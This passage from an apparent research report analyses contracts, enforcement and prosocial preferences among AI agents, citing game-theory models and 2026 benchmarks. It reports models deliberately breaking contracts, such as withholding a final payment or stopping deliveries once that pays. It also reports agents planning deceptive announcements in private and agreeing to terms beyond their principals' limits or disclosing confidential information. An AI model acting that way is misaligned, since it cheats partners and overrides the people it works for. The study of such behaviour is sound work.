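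A must also distinguish a breach from bad luck. Suppose δ is 0.8, neither agent defects first, and each round has a one-in-ten chance of an accident that looks like a defection. If any apparent defection ends cooperation for good, the agents have only a 35% chance of still cooperating after ten rounds. Each expects a total payoff of about 12.1, compared with 15 if there were no accidents.

The agents can do better by forgiving. One round of mutual defection is too mild a punishment, because the defector loses 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, less than the 2 it gained. Two rounds are enough, even with the accidents, and if the agents then return to cooperation, each expects about 13.7. But they need to agree on when a punishment starts and ends. If B punishes A for something A considers an accident, A may treat the punishment as a new breach and retaliate.

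The agents can avoid even this loss with a payment. An agent whose work looks bad could voluntarily pay its partner 2.5, and both could carry on cooperating. If refusing to pay would end cooperation, the agent would lose 2 in every later round. With a δ of 0.8, those losses have a present value of 8, so the agent does better to pay. This is the same fine as in the escrow contract, but the agents enforce it themselves.

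Current models don't manage all of this reliably. Under repetition in CoopEval, they fell well short of full cooperation, although δ was 0.8.

### How a contract can undermine a relationship

External enforcement can make relational contracts harder to keep. Suppose a new escrow service offers A and B an imperfect contract under which each would earn 2. While they trust each other, they already earn 3 and don't need it. But if trust breaks down, they can now fall back on the contract and earn 2 instead of 1. A defector therefore has less to lose, and the required δ rises to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or 2/3.

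| Payoff after a breakdown | Required δ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 |

If δ is 0.6 and there is no escrow service, A and B can earn 3 each by trust alone. Once the service exists, neither can trust the other, and they earn 2 each.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, prove that a sufficiently good formal contract between a firm and a worker can make every relational contract between them impossible, including one that would have achieved the best outcome.

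Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993, working paper) describe a firm that can pay a worker two bonuses. The first depends on an objective measure, such as sales, and a court can enforce it. The second depends on the worker's real contribution, which both sides can see but no court can verify. The firm pays the second only if the relationship is worth more to it than the money it would save by refusing.

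The objective measure is imperfect because on some days effort improves the measured result more than the real contribution, and on other days less. The more this difference varies from day to day, the worse the measure is. With a better measure, the firm has less to lose by breaking its promise, because it can manage fairly well with the enforceable bonus alone.

A more accurate measure can cut the firm's profit by more than half. Baker and colleagues illustrate their model with a discount rate of 8%, among other values. With those values, and with a successful result by the worker worth 1, their formulas give a profit of about 0.058 per period when the variance of the measure's distortion is 3. If the variance falls to 0.9, the firm can no longer credibly promise any discretionary bonus, and its profit falls to about 0.024.

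The effect reverses if the measure is so poor that the firm would rather close than rely on it alone. A small improvement in the measure then makes the relationship more profitable but doesn't give the firm a better alternative to it. The firm has more to lose by breaking its promise, so it can credibly promise a larger discretionary bonus.

### How a contract can support a relationship

A contract can also reduce what an agent gains by defecting. In the earlier hidden-effort example, the contract ruled out only open skimping. Each agent earned 3 if both made a high effort, 2 if neither did, and 3.5 if it alone slacked.

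Under that contract, a breakdown leaves each agent with 2 instead of 1, which weakens the threat. But the temptation payoff also falls from 5 to 3.5, so future dealings have to offset only a small gain from defecting. The required δ is (3.5 − 3)/(3.5 − 2), or 1/3, lower than the 1/2 needed without any contract.

This advantage disappears if the contract improves the fallback without reducing the temptation further. If a breakdown left each agent with 2.9, the required δ would be 5/6, but the agents would lose little if trust failed, since 2.9 is almost as good as 3. A contract that sets the fallback at 2 and leaves the temptation at 5 is more harmful, because it can destroy trust and leave each agent with 2 instead of 3.

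Watson and colleagues question a different assumption in the model of Baker and colleagues, that a broken promise ends the relational contract for good. They instead let the parties renegotiate both their relationship and the enforced terms in every period, even after a breach. They prove that, under some technical conditions, stronger external enforcement then never lowers the parties' total payoff. A better formal contract can't become a tempting alternative to cooperation, because the parties always renegotiate to the best combination of formal contract and cooperation.

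The main example is a worker whose effort costs 0.25 and is worth 1 to a manager. The manager can buy monitoring that detects low effort with probability μ, at a cost of 0.75μ. Both sides see the result but can't prove it to a court, which can enforce only the level of monitoring. The two sides have equal bargaining power, and δ is 0.75.

If the level of monitoring, μ, must be the same in every period, the worker makes an effort only if μ is at least 0.53. After subtracting the costs of effort and monitoring, the two sides are left with 0.35 per period. They are left with 0.58 per period if their contract instead sets μ at 1 for all future periods and they agree each period to lower it to 0.22 for that period only.

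The strict terms help even though the parties never use them. They are the starting point for the next negotiation, in which the worker gets a better deal after a good result than after a bad one. Strict terms widen the gap between the best and worst deals the worker can expect, so a smaller chance of detection is enough to motivate the worker today. Watson and colleagues note that many organisations similarly have strict attendance rules that managers routinely let employees bend.

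Which of the two models fits AI agents depends partly on what happens after a breach. If principals permanently blacklist any agent that breaks a promise, the fallback matters as it does in Baker and colleagues' model. It matters less if the agents can repair the relationship, but repair in the second model is demanding. The agents must reach the best available agreement every time and let unprovable past conduct affect how they divide the gains.

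Evidence from real firms mostly suggests that formal and relational contracts support each other. Watson and colleagues cite a 2002 study of formerly planned economies by Simon Johnson, John McMillan and Christopher Woodruff. Firms there relied mainly on informal arrangements, which worked better where legal institutions had improved. Several studies of contracts between firms in developed economies also found that relationships were more effective where contracting was more formal. These are correlations, though, and firms that expect a long relationship have reason to invest in both kinds of contract.

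### Whether enforcement makes people less trustworthy

Enforcement might also change how willing people are to keep a promise when they would gain by breaking it. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that this can happen through selection. In their game, each player gets $0.50 if the first stays out of the deal, and $1.50 if the first enters and the second performs. If the second breaches, the first gets $1.50 and the second $1.20 when the contract is enforced, but $0.20 and $2.50 when it isn't. Each player's average payoff after a breach therefore depends on how likely enforcement is.

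| Chance of enforcement | Second player's average | First player's average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.37 | $0.33 |
| 50% | $1.85 | $0.85 |
| 90% | $1.33 | $1.37 |

At 90% enforcement, a breach earns the second player less than the $1.50 from performing, so even a selfish player performs. At 10%, a first player who expects a breach does better by staying out. First players therefore choose their partners carefully, and honest partners get more deals. At 50%, a breach is profitable for the second player, but the first player still does better by entering. First players then deal with anyone, and dishonest partners earn more than honest ones. If successful types spread, honesty should decline at medium enforcement and grow at low enforcement.

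This mechanism doesn't depend on anyone feeling distrusted. It could work among AI agents if principals replaced agents that earned less, but when enforcement is weak, it would reward honest agents only if their partners could recognise them.

Bohnet and colleagues tested the prediction with 154 students in six sessions at Berkeley and Harvard. In five sessions, they matched players at random in each of nine rounds. The chance of enforcement was 10%, 50% or 90% in the first three rounds, depending on the session, and 10% in the last six. In these sessions, the share of deals that second players performed rose from 41% in round four to 77% in round nine, even though breaching paid much better.

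In the study's statistical analysis, second players were more likely to perform if their group had a history of low enforcement, and less likely if it had a history of medium enforcement. But the results differ sharply between the two universities. The table shows the share of deals performed in the last six rounds, calculated from the round-by-round data.

| Chance of enforcement in rounds 1–3 | Berkeley | Harvard |
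|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 65% |
| 50% | 32% | 88% |
| 90% | 52% | not tested |

The Berkeley results fit the prediction, but the Harvard results contradict it. Each cell of the experiment had only one group of students, so either pattern could reflect differences between the groups. The model also assumes that players attract more deals by being honest, which couldn't happen here because players saw only the group's overall results. The experiment therefore gives only weak support to the idea that intermediate levels of enforcement erode honesty.

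In a field experiment published in 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres began fining parents ten shekels for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt obliged to be on time but came to see the fine as the price of extra care. The fine was small, so the result doesn't show that a large one would fail.

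In a laboratory experiment that Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld published in 2006, one participant had 120 points and could give some to another, who received twice the amount given. The recipient could first require a gift of at least 10 points. Givers gave an average of 23 points when the recipient set no minimum and 17.5 when the recipient set one. Many givers saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

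Later repetitions weakened the practical conclusion. In 2012, Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner reported four repetitions of the experiment with 476 participants. They again found that control made some people give less, but the loss was usually too small to cancel the benefit of the minimum.

The participants in all these experiments were people. Language models have learned from human writing, so they might also treat a fine as a price or give less to a partner that sets a minimum. But a developer can't infer either response from the behaviour of parents and students. An agent told only to maximise its own payoff, for example, would have no goodwill that a fine could reduce.

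## How well AI agents draft, revise and keep agreements

An agent may break an agreement because it lacks the skill to plan well or read the terms correctly, or because it is disposed to cheat when cheating is profitable. A fine gives an agent a reason not to cheat, but it doesn't show a confused agent what the contract requires.

Both kinds of failure appeared in two sets of experiments from 2026. Wyse and colleagues built CT-Bench around a board game, and Sajja and Zimmermann simulated a supply business in a test called ContractSim.

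### Promises and contracts on a board

In CT-Bench, agents Red and Blue start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. For each move, an agent gives up one chip of the colour of the square it enters. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips. An agent that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and one that doesn't scores nothing. If both take a shortest route, they score 140 points in total.

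Most routes cross squares of both colours, so the agents often need each other's chips. In the main version of the game, each agent can only promise to use its own chips for some of the other's later moves, because swapping chips on the spot isn't allowed. It can refuse when the time comes.

Each agent can finish alone on 20 of the 80 boards, and neither can on another 20. On the other 40, Red can finish alone but Blue needs at least one of Red's chips. Six models from 2025 played against copies of themselves. The researchers told them to be selfish and gave each agent a good route for both players, so that the results would depend more on bargaining than on finding a route.

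With no contract, the agents broke 32% of their promises on average, but the rate varied greatly by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1%, GPT-4.1 broke 23%, and the smaller of two Qwen models broke 94%.

In other games, the agents could negotiate a contract before the first move. Wyse and colleagues compared three kinds of contract. In the first, a separate model turned the agreed terms into code, which made the promised payment whenever an agent entered a listed square. In the second, the terms stayed in ordinary language, and the separate model reread the negotiation at each turn to decide whether the terms covered the move. In the third, agents could promise each other up to 20 of their points for reaching the goal.

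| Contract | Joint score, as a share of the maximum | Both agents finish | Both gain on unequal boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 60% | 0% |
| Coded payments | 0.89 | 79% | 6% |
| Payments in ordinary language | 0.75 | 57% | 9% |
| Shared points | 0.78 | 62% | 10% |

Only the coded payments clearly raised the joint score, and they did not make the agents much more honest. Agents made 38% fewer promises outside the contract but still broke 29% of them.

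Coded payments also protected an agent from a partner that cheated. Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with the smaller Qwen model on boards where neither could finish alone. When Qwen moved first without a contract, GPT-4.1 kept 34 of its 43 promises and Qwen kept 6 of 102. Qwen averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. With coded payments, Qwen averaged 65.2 and GPT-4.1 averaged 48.5.

Most of the models played each board only once under each kind of contract, so small differences may be due to chance. GPT-4.1 played each board five times, and the contracts ranked in the same order.

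### Contracts that cover too little

On boards where neither agent could finish alone, both finished 61% of the time without a contract. The rate was higher with coded payments (79%) and lower with a contract in ordinary language (46%).

Under both ordinary-language and coded contracts, each agent's partner promised to cover about 1.3 squares on average, but the agent needed two. Agents had to make up the difference with further promises. Those with ordinary-language contracts proposed only 1.4 further arrangements per game, compared with 3.0 for those with coded contracts. Partners accepted about half of the proposals in each case.

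When agents declined to trade, they cited the contract in their written reasoning 94% of the time if it was in ordinary language and 74% if it was in code. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the agents relied too heavily on insufficient contracts. The coded version may have reduced this mistake because it ended with a list of squares that both agents had to approve, which made a missing square easier to notice. Faulty enforcement is a less likely explanation, because the model that interpreted the contracts made only three mistakes in the 1,155 moves it approved, although this figure leaves out any moves it wrongly refused.

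Agents also overlooked facts in their prompts. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, Blue insisted that it could reach the goal alone, which was impossible on that board. Red's prompt included Blue's best route and the chips it required, but Red agreed that Blue didn't need help and offered an extra green chip to win Blue's consent.

On an unequal board, Red might be able to finish alone with 70 points while Blue would get nothing, so Red gains only from a deal that leaves it with more than 70. If Red uses its chips for one of Blue's moves and Blue uses its chips for two of Red's, Red ends with 75 points and Blue with 65. Without a contract, no model left both sides better off on any unequal board. When agents could swap chips immediately, both sides gained on 20% of these boards, so the delay between promising chips and providing them was part of the problem.

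Coded payments raised Blue's average score on unequal boards by 68% but made no significant difference to Red's. In 49% of these contracts, the two agents covered the same number of squares. Such a deal would leave Red in the example with 70 points, no more than it could earn alone. Contracts for sharing points were often one-sided instead, and on 39% of unequal boards only one agent received any points from the other.

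### Negotiating a supply contract

ContractSim tests longer agreements with newer models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol). A customer and a caterer have up to 50 rounds to negotiate prices, deliveries and payments. The contract then runs for 11 weeks, in which six payments alternate with five deliveries. The caterer has to buy ingredients, and in the harder settings ingredient prices change at random, part of an order may not arrive, and stock can spoil. Only the caterer knows how likely these problems are.

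Every pairing of the three models negotiated three times in each of six settings. The models reached a deal in 159 of 162 negotiations, or 98.1%. But in 15.1% of the deals, at least one side could expect to do worse than with no deal.

The average deal benefited both sides for all nine pairings in the four easier settings, but for only three pairings in the hardest setting, where margins are thin. There, the ingredients for a bowl of soup cost the caterer $2.50 on average, before any losses in transit, and the customer values the soup at only $3.

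The agents also passed over good offers. In 14% to 32% of the deals, depending on the model, caterers ended up with worse terms than the customer had offered earlier.

The simple rule that outperformed the models starts with an ambitious target, lowers it as the deadline approaches, and proposes small changes to the other side's last offer. The comparison somewhat favours the rule, because Sajja and Zimmermann ran it with many walk-away points and kept the best contracts, whereas the result for each pairing of models is an average of three negotiations.

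No agent added a clause for unexpected events unless its prompt suggested one. Such a clause might let the caterer make up a shortfall the following week. When prompted, agents did add clauses, but these hardly made the contracts easier to fulfil. Sajja and Zimmermann calculated that well-chosen clauses could have raised both sides' payoffs, so the agents needed the skill to choose useful clauses as well as a reminder to include them.

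### Keeping the contract

To test how agents carry out contracts separately from how they negotiate them, Sajja and Zimmermann gave the agents 180 contracts they had not negotiated. Each agent played against programs that acted as the three model contractors: the complier, the exploiter and the conditional complier, which stops complying once its partner breaks the contract. In ContractSim, the exploiter does nothing, so it never pays as a customer or delivers as a caterer.

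The models broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games against a conditional complier. The table also gives the share of these breaches that were deliberate.

| Model | Breaches as customer | Share deliberate | Breaches as caterer | Share deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 90% | 42% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 96% | 16% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 95% | 29% | 50% |

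For comparison, the complier never broke a contract as a customer, and it broke contracts in about 3% of games as a caterer because of bad luck.

As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically paid until all the food had arrived and then withheld the last payment. It earned 366 on average, compared with 344 for a customer that honored the contract. The conditional complier can't punish this breach because it has no more food to hold back.

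The agents broke contracts about as often when a careful agent could fulfil them 95% of the time as when it could fulfil them only 55% of the time, so difficult terms don't explain the breaches. Clauses that excused some shortfalls also made little difference.

The agents were better at protecting themselves. When a partner broke the contract first, they broke it too in at least 89.5% of games, though some were slow to do so. When a customer never paid, GPT-5.6 Sol spent nothing on ingredients, while Claude Opus 5 lost about $20 before it stopped.

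A disposition to keep contracts can benefit an agent even without enforcement if partners can recognise it. In the original prisoner's dilemma between A and B, suppose each earns 1 without a deal, and B knows A's plan before it signs. If A plans to defect, B would earn 0 by signing, so it refuses and A earns 1. If A plans to cooperate, B signs and A earns 3. A therefore gains from being able to adopt an honest plan and stick to it, even though it could earn 5 by defecting once B has signed. Philosophers call sticking to such a plan resolute choice. Sajja and Zimmermann prove a general version of this result, but point out that it doesn't rule out small breaches. If a customer plans to withhold only the last payment, the caterer may still prefer the contract to no deal.

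### Cheating and miscalculating

Sajja and Zimmermann had Claude Opus 5.5 sort the breaches by reading the agents' reasoning and the record of each game. It labelled a breach deliberate if the agent knowingly did less than it owed in order to profit, and otherwise attributed the breach to bad planning or a misreading of the contract. The labels are preliminary because the model sorted each breach only once, and 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 breaches as a customer had no usable reasoning.

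The models seldom broke a contract by mistake as customers, because paying a scheduled sum takes little skill. Catering is harder because it requires ordering enough stock for an uncertain future. Two-thirds of Gemini 3.6 Flash's breaches as a caterer came from bad planning. It cheated deliberately in only about 4% of its games in that role, compared with about 37% for Claude Opus 5. In one game, Claude Opus 5 delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients, then stopped on purpose.

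If agents stop breaking contracts when they believe they have something to lose, they were already able to keep them. Sajja and Zimmermann tested this by adding a line to the prompt. One version told agents not to break the contract unless the other side had done so. Another told them that the game would be repeated and that they might lose future contracts if they broke this one. These additions cut the breach rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%. Advice to plan ahead had no significant effect on its own.

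Keeping contracts reduced the agents' payoffs to about the complier's level when they were customers and to well below it when they were caterers. The complier also kept its contracts, so the agents' lower payoffs as caterers probably reflect a lack of skill, for instance in buying the right quantities.

These results don't show how agents behave by default, because the researchers told the agents in ContractSim to maximise their own utility and those in CT-Bench to be selfish. Many principals may give similar instructions, though. ContractSim also doesn't let the parties talk or renegotiate after signing. A caterer with unexpectedly high costs had to accept the loss or break the contract, whereas in practice it might have asked for better terms. The ban on renegotiation doesn't explain why a customer would withhold the last payment.

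The same model may also behave differently in another setting. Sajja and Zimmermann retold the catering game as a story about AI hosting and multiplied every sum of money by 1,000. Across both roles and all opponents, Claude Opus 5's rate of unprovoked breaches rose from 32% to 57%, while Gemini 3.6 Flash's hardly changed.

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found even larger differences between games. Three frontier models played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others and then made its move. The same model could keep all its announcements in one game and break almost all of them in another. In the conditions with the most deception, agents had already planned more than 90% of the broken announcements in private. Some models treated announcements as binding and others as idle talk, which produced differences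 in payoff that lasted from the first round to the last. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier models also readily break public promises in games played only once.

Some promises fail even though the agent has nothing to gain by breaking them. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines agents that promise things their setup doesn't allow them to do. For example, an agent might offer to report back tomorrow although nothing will restart it then. Fining the agent wouldn't enable it to keep that promise.

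### Which breaches enforcement could repair

An escrow service could stop customers from withholding the last payment, because it can verify both the delivery and the payment. The customer would have to deposit the money before the caterer made the final delivery.

A caterer's incentive to stop delivering early depends on when the customer pays. One contract in ContractSim requires the same delivery every week for five weeks, for a total of $180. After the fourth payment, the customer has paid $173 and the caterer still owes two deliveries. The ingredients for these would cost about $48 at average prices, ignoring losses and leftover stock, but the customer owes only $7 more, so the caterer gains about $41 by stopping.

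Either a deposit above $41 or later payments would remove this incentive. But the caterer starts with only $40, so it couldn't fund the deposit before the customer's first payment. It also needs early payments to buy ingredients.

Planning failures are harder to fix with fines. A caterer that has run out of basil can't deliver pasta with pesto, however large the fine. The threat of a fine might lead it to keep more stock or turn down risky contracts, and paying it would compensate the customer. But an agent that doesn't know how to plan for shortages will keep paying fines.

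Enforcement can make the results of bad drafting worse. An agent that has agreed to a losing contract could cut its losses by breaking it, but under perfect enforcement it has to carry on or pay a penalty.

Such a deal may harm a principal who did not authorise it. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents follow their principals' instructions when negotiating. Across 17 models, 48% of 13,755 agreements involved terms beyond the principal's limit, a decision that needed the principal's approval, or the disclosure of confidential information. The share was 18% for the best model and 96% for a very small one. An escrow service that checked only whether both agents had accepted would enforce all of these agreements.

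### Changing an agreement

Agents can also fail to adjust when their instructions change. In some negotiations in *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, the principal tightened its limit partway through. Of the agreements reached after the change, 15% violated the new limit. Most of these (13% of all agreements reached after the change) met the old limit, which suggests that the agents were still following it.

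Agents can also misjudge who may cancel a promise. If A has promised B a report, B can release A from the promise, but a third agent in the same chat can't. According to *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), smaller models kept promises that the other party had already released. Larger models, and models that reason before they answer, dropped promises when anyone told them to directly. Nearly all the models took up a released promise again when a bystander told them to. A ledger could prevent some of these mistakes by accepting a release only from the party entitled to give it.

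Recent models renegotiate some agreements very skilfully, but their skill can leave both sides worse off. In *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a hold-up problem with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. A seller could spend $8,000 to adapt a product for one buyer, which raised its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. No court could verify whether the seller had adapted it. The table compares the agents with the human participants in Hoppe and Schmitz's experiment, who played for much smaller sums.

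| Contract | People who adapted | Agents that adapted |
|---|---|---|
| None: the buyer names a price | 41.5% | 0% |
| The buyer may buy at $15,000 or name a new price | 67.2% | 0% |
| The buyer may buy at $15,000, with no other sale allowed | 90.9% | 100% |

The sellers didn't adapt because they foresaw that, once they had spent the $8,000, a buyer free to name a new price would offer almost nothing. They made the same choices when Yao and colleagues removed the instruction to maximise profit, so that instruction wasn't the cause. Across all versions of the experiment in which the buyer could name a price, only 2 of 5,194 sellers adapted. However, the agents always acted as sales or procurement agents in a single deal and couldn't talk freely.

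An option can even prevent an investment that would otherwise happen. When there was no contract and the seller rather than the buyer made the final offer, every seller adapted the product and charged almost the full $22,000. With the option, the buyer could insist on paying $15,000 for the adapted product, leaving the seller $7,000 after costs. Sellers could get about $10,000 for the unadapted product, so none of them adapted it.

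The AI sellers also showed no tendency to refuse an unfair price when refusing would lose them money. Yao and colleagues offered 768 of them a low price for a product that had already been adapted, and all accepted.

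## Whether agents must care about one another's welfare

In the hidden-effort example, no fine can stop A and B from slacking, because the escrow service gets the same receipt whether or not they check their figures. Huang and colleagues, whose theorem concerns losses that no mechanism can remove, argue that developers should build prosocial agents, which value others' welfare as well as their own payoff.

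Such an agent chooses the action that maximises

V = u + λW,

where u is its own payoff, W is the total payoff of all the agents (its own included) and λ is a weight of zero or more. An agent with λ = 0 is self-interested. One with λ = 1 counts its own payoff twice, once in u and once in W, and its partner's payoff once. In general, the agent values its partner's payoff at λ/(1 + λ) of its own.

### How much care is enough

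Suppose B makes a high effort. If A does too, A earns 3 and the total is 6. If A slacks, it earns 3.5 but the total falls to 4.5. A therefore prefers high effort if

3 + 6λ ≥ 3.5 + 4.5λ,

which means λ must be at least 1/3. With that weight, A values B's payoff a quarter as much as its own. Slacking would gain A 0.5 and cost B 2, so the two effects just balance.

If B slacks, A earns 1 by working hard, with a total of 4.5, and 2 by slacking, with a total of 4. A then prefers high effort only if λ is at least 2, and an agent with a λ that high works hard whatever its partner does. If λ is between 1/3 and 2, mutual high effort and mutual low effort are both equilibria, and each agent's choice depends on what it expects of the other. With a λ of 1, for example, A works hard if it believes there is at least a one-in-three chance that B will.

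The same calculation applies to the report's other examples. The table gives the smallest λ that makes cooperation stable or leads B to choose what is best for both.

| Situation | Smallest λ |
|---|---|
| Agents can skimp openly, no fine | 2 |
| Agents can skimp openly, fine of 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Contract rules out open skimping, effort is hidden | 0.33 |
| B chooses the route for chilled food | 0.33 |
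| B adapts its service, then A takes half the value | 0.25 |

Enforcement can thus reduce how much the agents have to care. A fine of 1.5 is too small to deter selfish agents but enough to deter agents with a λ of 0.5. A little care can also lead agents to put in hidden effort, which no fine can enforce.

Huang and colleagues prove that, except in certain ties, a large enough λ makes the best outcome an equilibrium in every state. But the agents must know which outcome is best. Even with goodwill, B can't reliably choose the right route if it can't tell a road day from a rail day. Bad equilibria can also remain, as mutual low effort does when λ is 1. And care can do harm in situations that aren't social dilemmas. Huang and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Ioannis Caragiannis and others that a similar kind of altruism makes outcomes worse in some congestion games, where the best route for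 one user depends on which routes the others take.

### What happened when models were told to care

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B. In 27,000 one-round games, two copies of a model played a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Half of the games also included a hidden choice between high and low effort. Each game came with a story, such as two AI companies deciding whether to enforce safeguards against fraud.

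The researchers told some agents to maximise their own payoff, told others to maximise the group's, and gave default agents neither instruction. The agents played without a contract, with a negotiated contract that nobody enforced, or with one that a program enforced. No contract could mention effort. The table shows how often both agents in the prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort cooperated with high effort, the best joint outcome.

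| | Selfish | Default | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No contract** | 0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |
| **Unenforced contract** | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100% |
| **Enforced contract** | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |

Prosocial agents with no contract did far better than selfish agents with an enforced one. Hidden effort seems to be the main reason. In the simpler games without it, selfish agents with enforced contracts were only 16 percentage points behind, a difference that could be due to chance.

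But the selfish agents lost less than these percentages suggest. In the story about safeguards, each company earns 46 if both enforce them with high effort. By the formula behind the games, the payoffs are 60 and 25 if one company slacks, and 18 each if both do. A game in which one company slacks counts as a failure, even though the two companies together earn 85 out of a possible 92. Selfish agents with enforced contracts earned 63% of the payoffs that prosocial agents earned without any.

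The prosocial agents' near-perfect score is also less impressive than it looks, because their prosociality was only a line in the prompt telling them to maximise the same total that the experiment measured. The score shows that the models could find the best joint outcome when asked to, but not that a developer could give them a lasting concern for others.

Without a contract, default agents running GPT-5.4 and Gemma never reached the best outcome. With an unenforced contract, they reached it in 93.3% and 100% of games, respectively, even though the contract couldn't specify high effort. Enforcing the contract did not improve these results on average. One likely reason is that a sample prompt in the paper tells agents to honour their commitment, so they may have been following instructions. Among selfish agents, an unenforced contract helped only GPT-5.4 Mini, which reached the best outcome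 in 52% of games, while the other four models never reached it.

### Fishing from a shared lake

Huang and colleagues also ran 900 longer simulations in which five agents fished from a lake for up to 12 months. The lake starts with 100 tons of fish, and after each month's catch the remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the lake stays full and the group catches 600 tons in a year. In half of the runs, the growth rate varied at random instead.

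Groups of five prosocial agents caught about 120 tons more than groups of five selfish ones, and their lakes lasted about four months longer. Unenforced contracts added only about 30 tons. Enforced contracts didn't increase the catch, and when the growth rate was fixed they reduced it by about 28 tons, because the agents set needlessly strict limits. One GPT-4o group, for example, limited each member to 1.5 tons a month until the lake recovered to 75 tons.

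The agents usually left inefficient limits in place, revising them in only 12.2% of the relevant rounds. Caring about the group didn't fix this. In one set of five runs, prosocial GPT-4o agents kept the fish from dying out in every run but caught almost nothing in three of them.

Selfish agents tried to take more than the sustainable amount in 28.2% of rounds under enforced contracts, compared with 38.7% under unenforced ones. The enforcement program cut their catches to the agreed limit, so the attempts did no damage, but these agents would be a danger wherever the program failed. In a small follow-up, Grok played under a fixed agreement. It broke the agreement in 4.0% of one-round games when told it was enforced and in 27.3% when told it was not.

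### How much current models care

Huang and colleagues estimated each model's λ from how default agents played the simpler games without a contract. They assumed that agents choose better options more often but sometimes make mistakes. GPT-4o, the oldest model, had a λ of at least 4.1. The estimates for the other four were between 0 and 0.11, and GPT-5.4 Mini played more competitively than a purely selfish agent would.

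A low estimate doesn't necessarily mean that a model is indifferent to others. The prompt made the model an adviser to a user and listed the points for each outcome, so a loyal adviser had reason to seek points for the user.

A single λ also cannot account for what the models did. In the prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort, an agent needs a λ of 2 to match its partner's high effort. GPT-5.4's estimated λ was 0.11, yet it usually made a high effort once it had an agreement. Something other than general concern for its partner must explain this, perhaps the instruction to honour the agreement or a tendency to keep promises.

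### Exploitation and selection

A caring agent benefits its partner even if the partner gives nothing back. Suppose A has a λ of 2 or more and B is selfish. A works hard and earns 1, while B slacks and earns 3.5. If A were selfish too, each would earn 2.

Huang and colleagues prove that in a strict social dilemma every agent does better if all cooperate fully than if all are selfish. But this result compares whole populations, and a single principal does best by sending a selfish agent to deal with caring ones. The researchers acknowledge that one selfish agent can cause a collapse. In the lake example, if four agents take 10 tons a month and the fifth takes 20, the stock falls to 80 tons after the first month and 40 after the second, and in the third month they empty the lake.

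Competition makes this worse. If a share x of all agents always work hard and the rest always slack, a hard worker earns 1 + 2x on average and a slacker earns 2 + 1.5x. The slacker earns more at every value of x, so principals who copy successful agents will gradually drop the hard workers. GPT-4o was the one model with a high λ, and Tewolde and colleagues report that it was also the model that lost its place in CoopEval's selection test without a mechanism.

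An agent can protect itself by cooperating only with partners that are likely to cooperate too, and a moderate λ is enough to make it do so. With a λ of 1, A slacks against a partner it knows to be selfish and earns 2, as a selfish agent would. A λ that is too high is riskier because the other agent's principal can exploit it. Suppose two principals openly set λ to 1 and their agents both work hard, earning 3 each. If A's principal openly lowers A's λ to 0, B expects A to slack and slacks as well, so A's principal gets 2 instead of 3. If B's λ were 3, B would work hard regardless, and A's principal would get 3.5.

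Agents can also leave bad partners. Ng and Shen cite an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2025) in which cooperation in public goods games rose from 0.19 to 0.85 when language-model agents could cut ties with defectors. That system also tracked reputations, and it works only if defectors can't return under new names.

All of this depends on recognising a partner's disposition. Suppose a share x of agents are conditional: they work hard with partners they take to be conditional and slack with everyone else. They always recognise each other, but mistake a selfish agent for one of their own with probability m. They earn at least as much as selfish agents if

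m ≤ x/(1 + x/2).

If half of all agents are conditional cooperators, they can tolerate being fooled by up to 40% of the selfish agents they meet. If only a tenth are, the limit is about 9.5%. Conditional cooperation is therefore hardest to establish while it is rare.

Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect each other's code for a prosocial instruction before working together. A line in a prompt is easy to check, but a principal could delete it after the inspection. A disposition in the model's weights would be harder to remove but also much harder to check. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful, because models are getting better at solving problems without it. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is working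 on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly, but trading partners would need access to each other's models to use these methods.

### Loyalty to the principal and harm to outsiders

An agent that cares about its partner may give away what belongs to its principal. Suppose agent A can choose between a deal that earns A and its partner B 4.5 each and one that earns A nothing and B 10. An agent that maximises only the total, as the prosocial agents in the experiments did, chooses the second deal. Huang and colleagues accept that maximising a total can produce unfair results. The problem does not arise in their games because the outcome with the highest total is also the fairest.

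The principal could limit the loss by setting λ itself, much as it sets a budget. An agent with a λ of 1 would choose the equal deal, while one with a λ of 1/3 would give up $1 only if its partner gained more than $4. A principal might well agree to this if its partners' agents did the same, since each side would sometimes benefit.

A partner could still exaggerate its needs. If B persuades A that a concession that costs A $1 is worth $5 to B, A will make it, even if it is really worth only $1 to B. A caring agent therefore needs evidence about its partner's welfare, which may be as hard to verify as effort.

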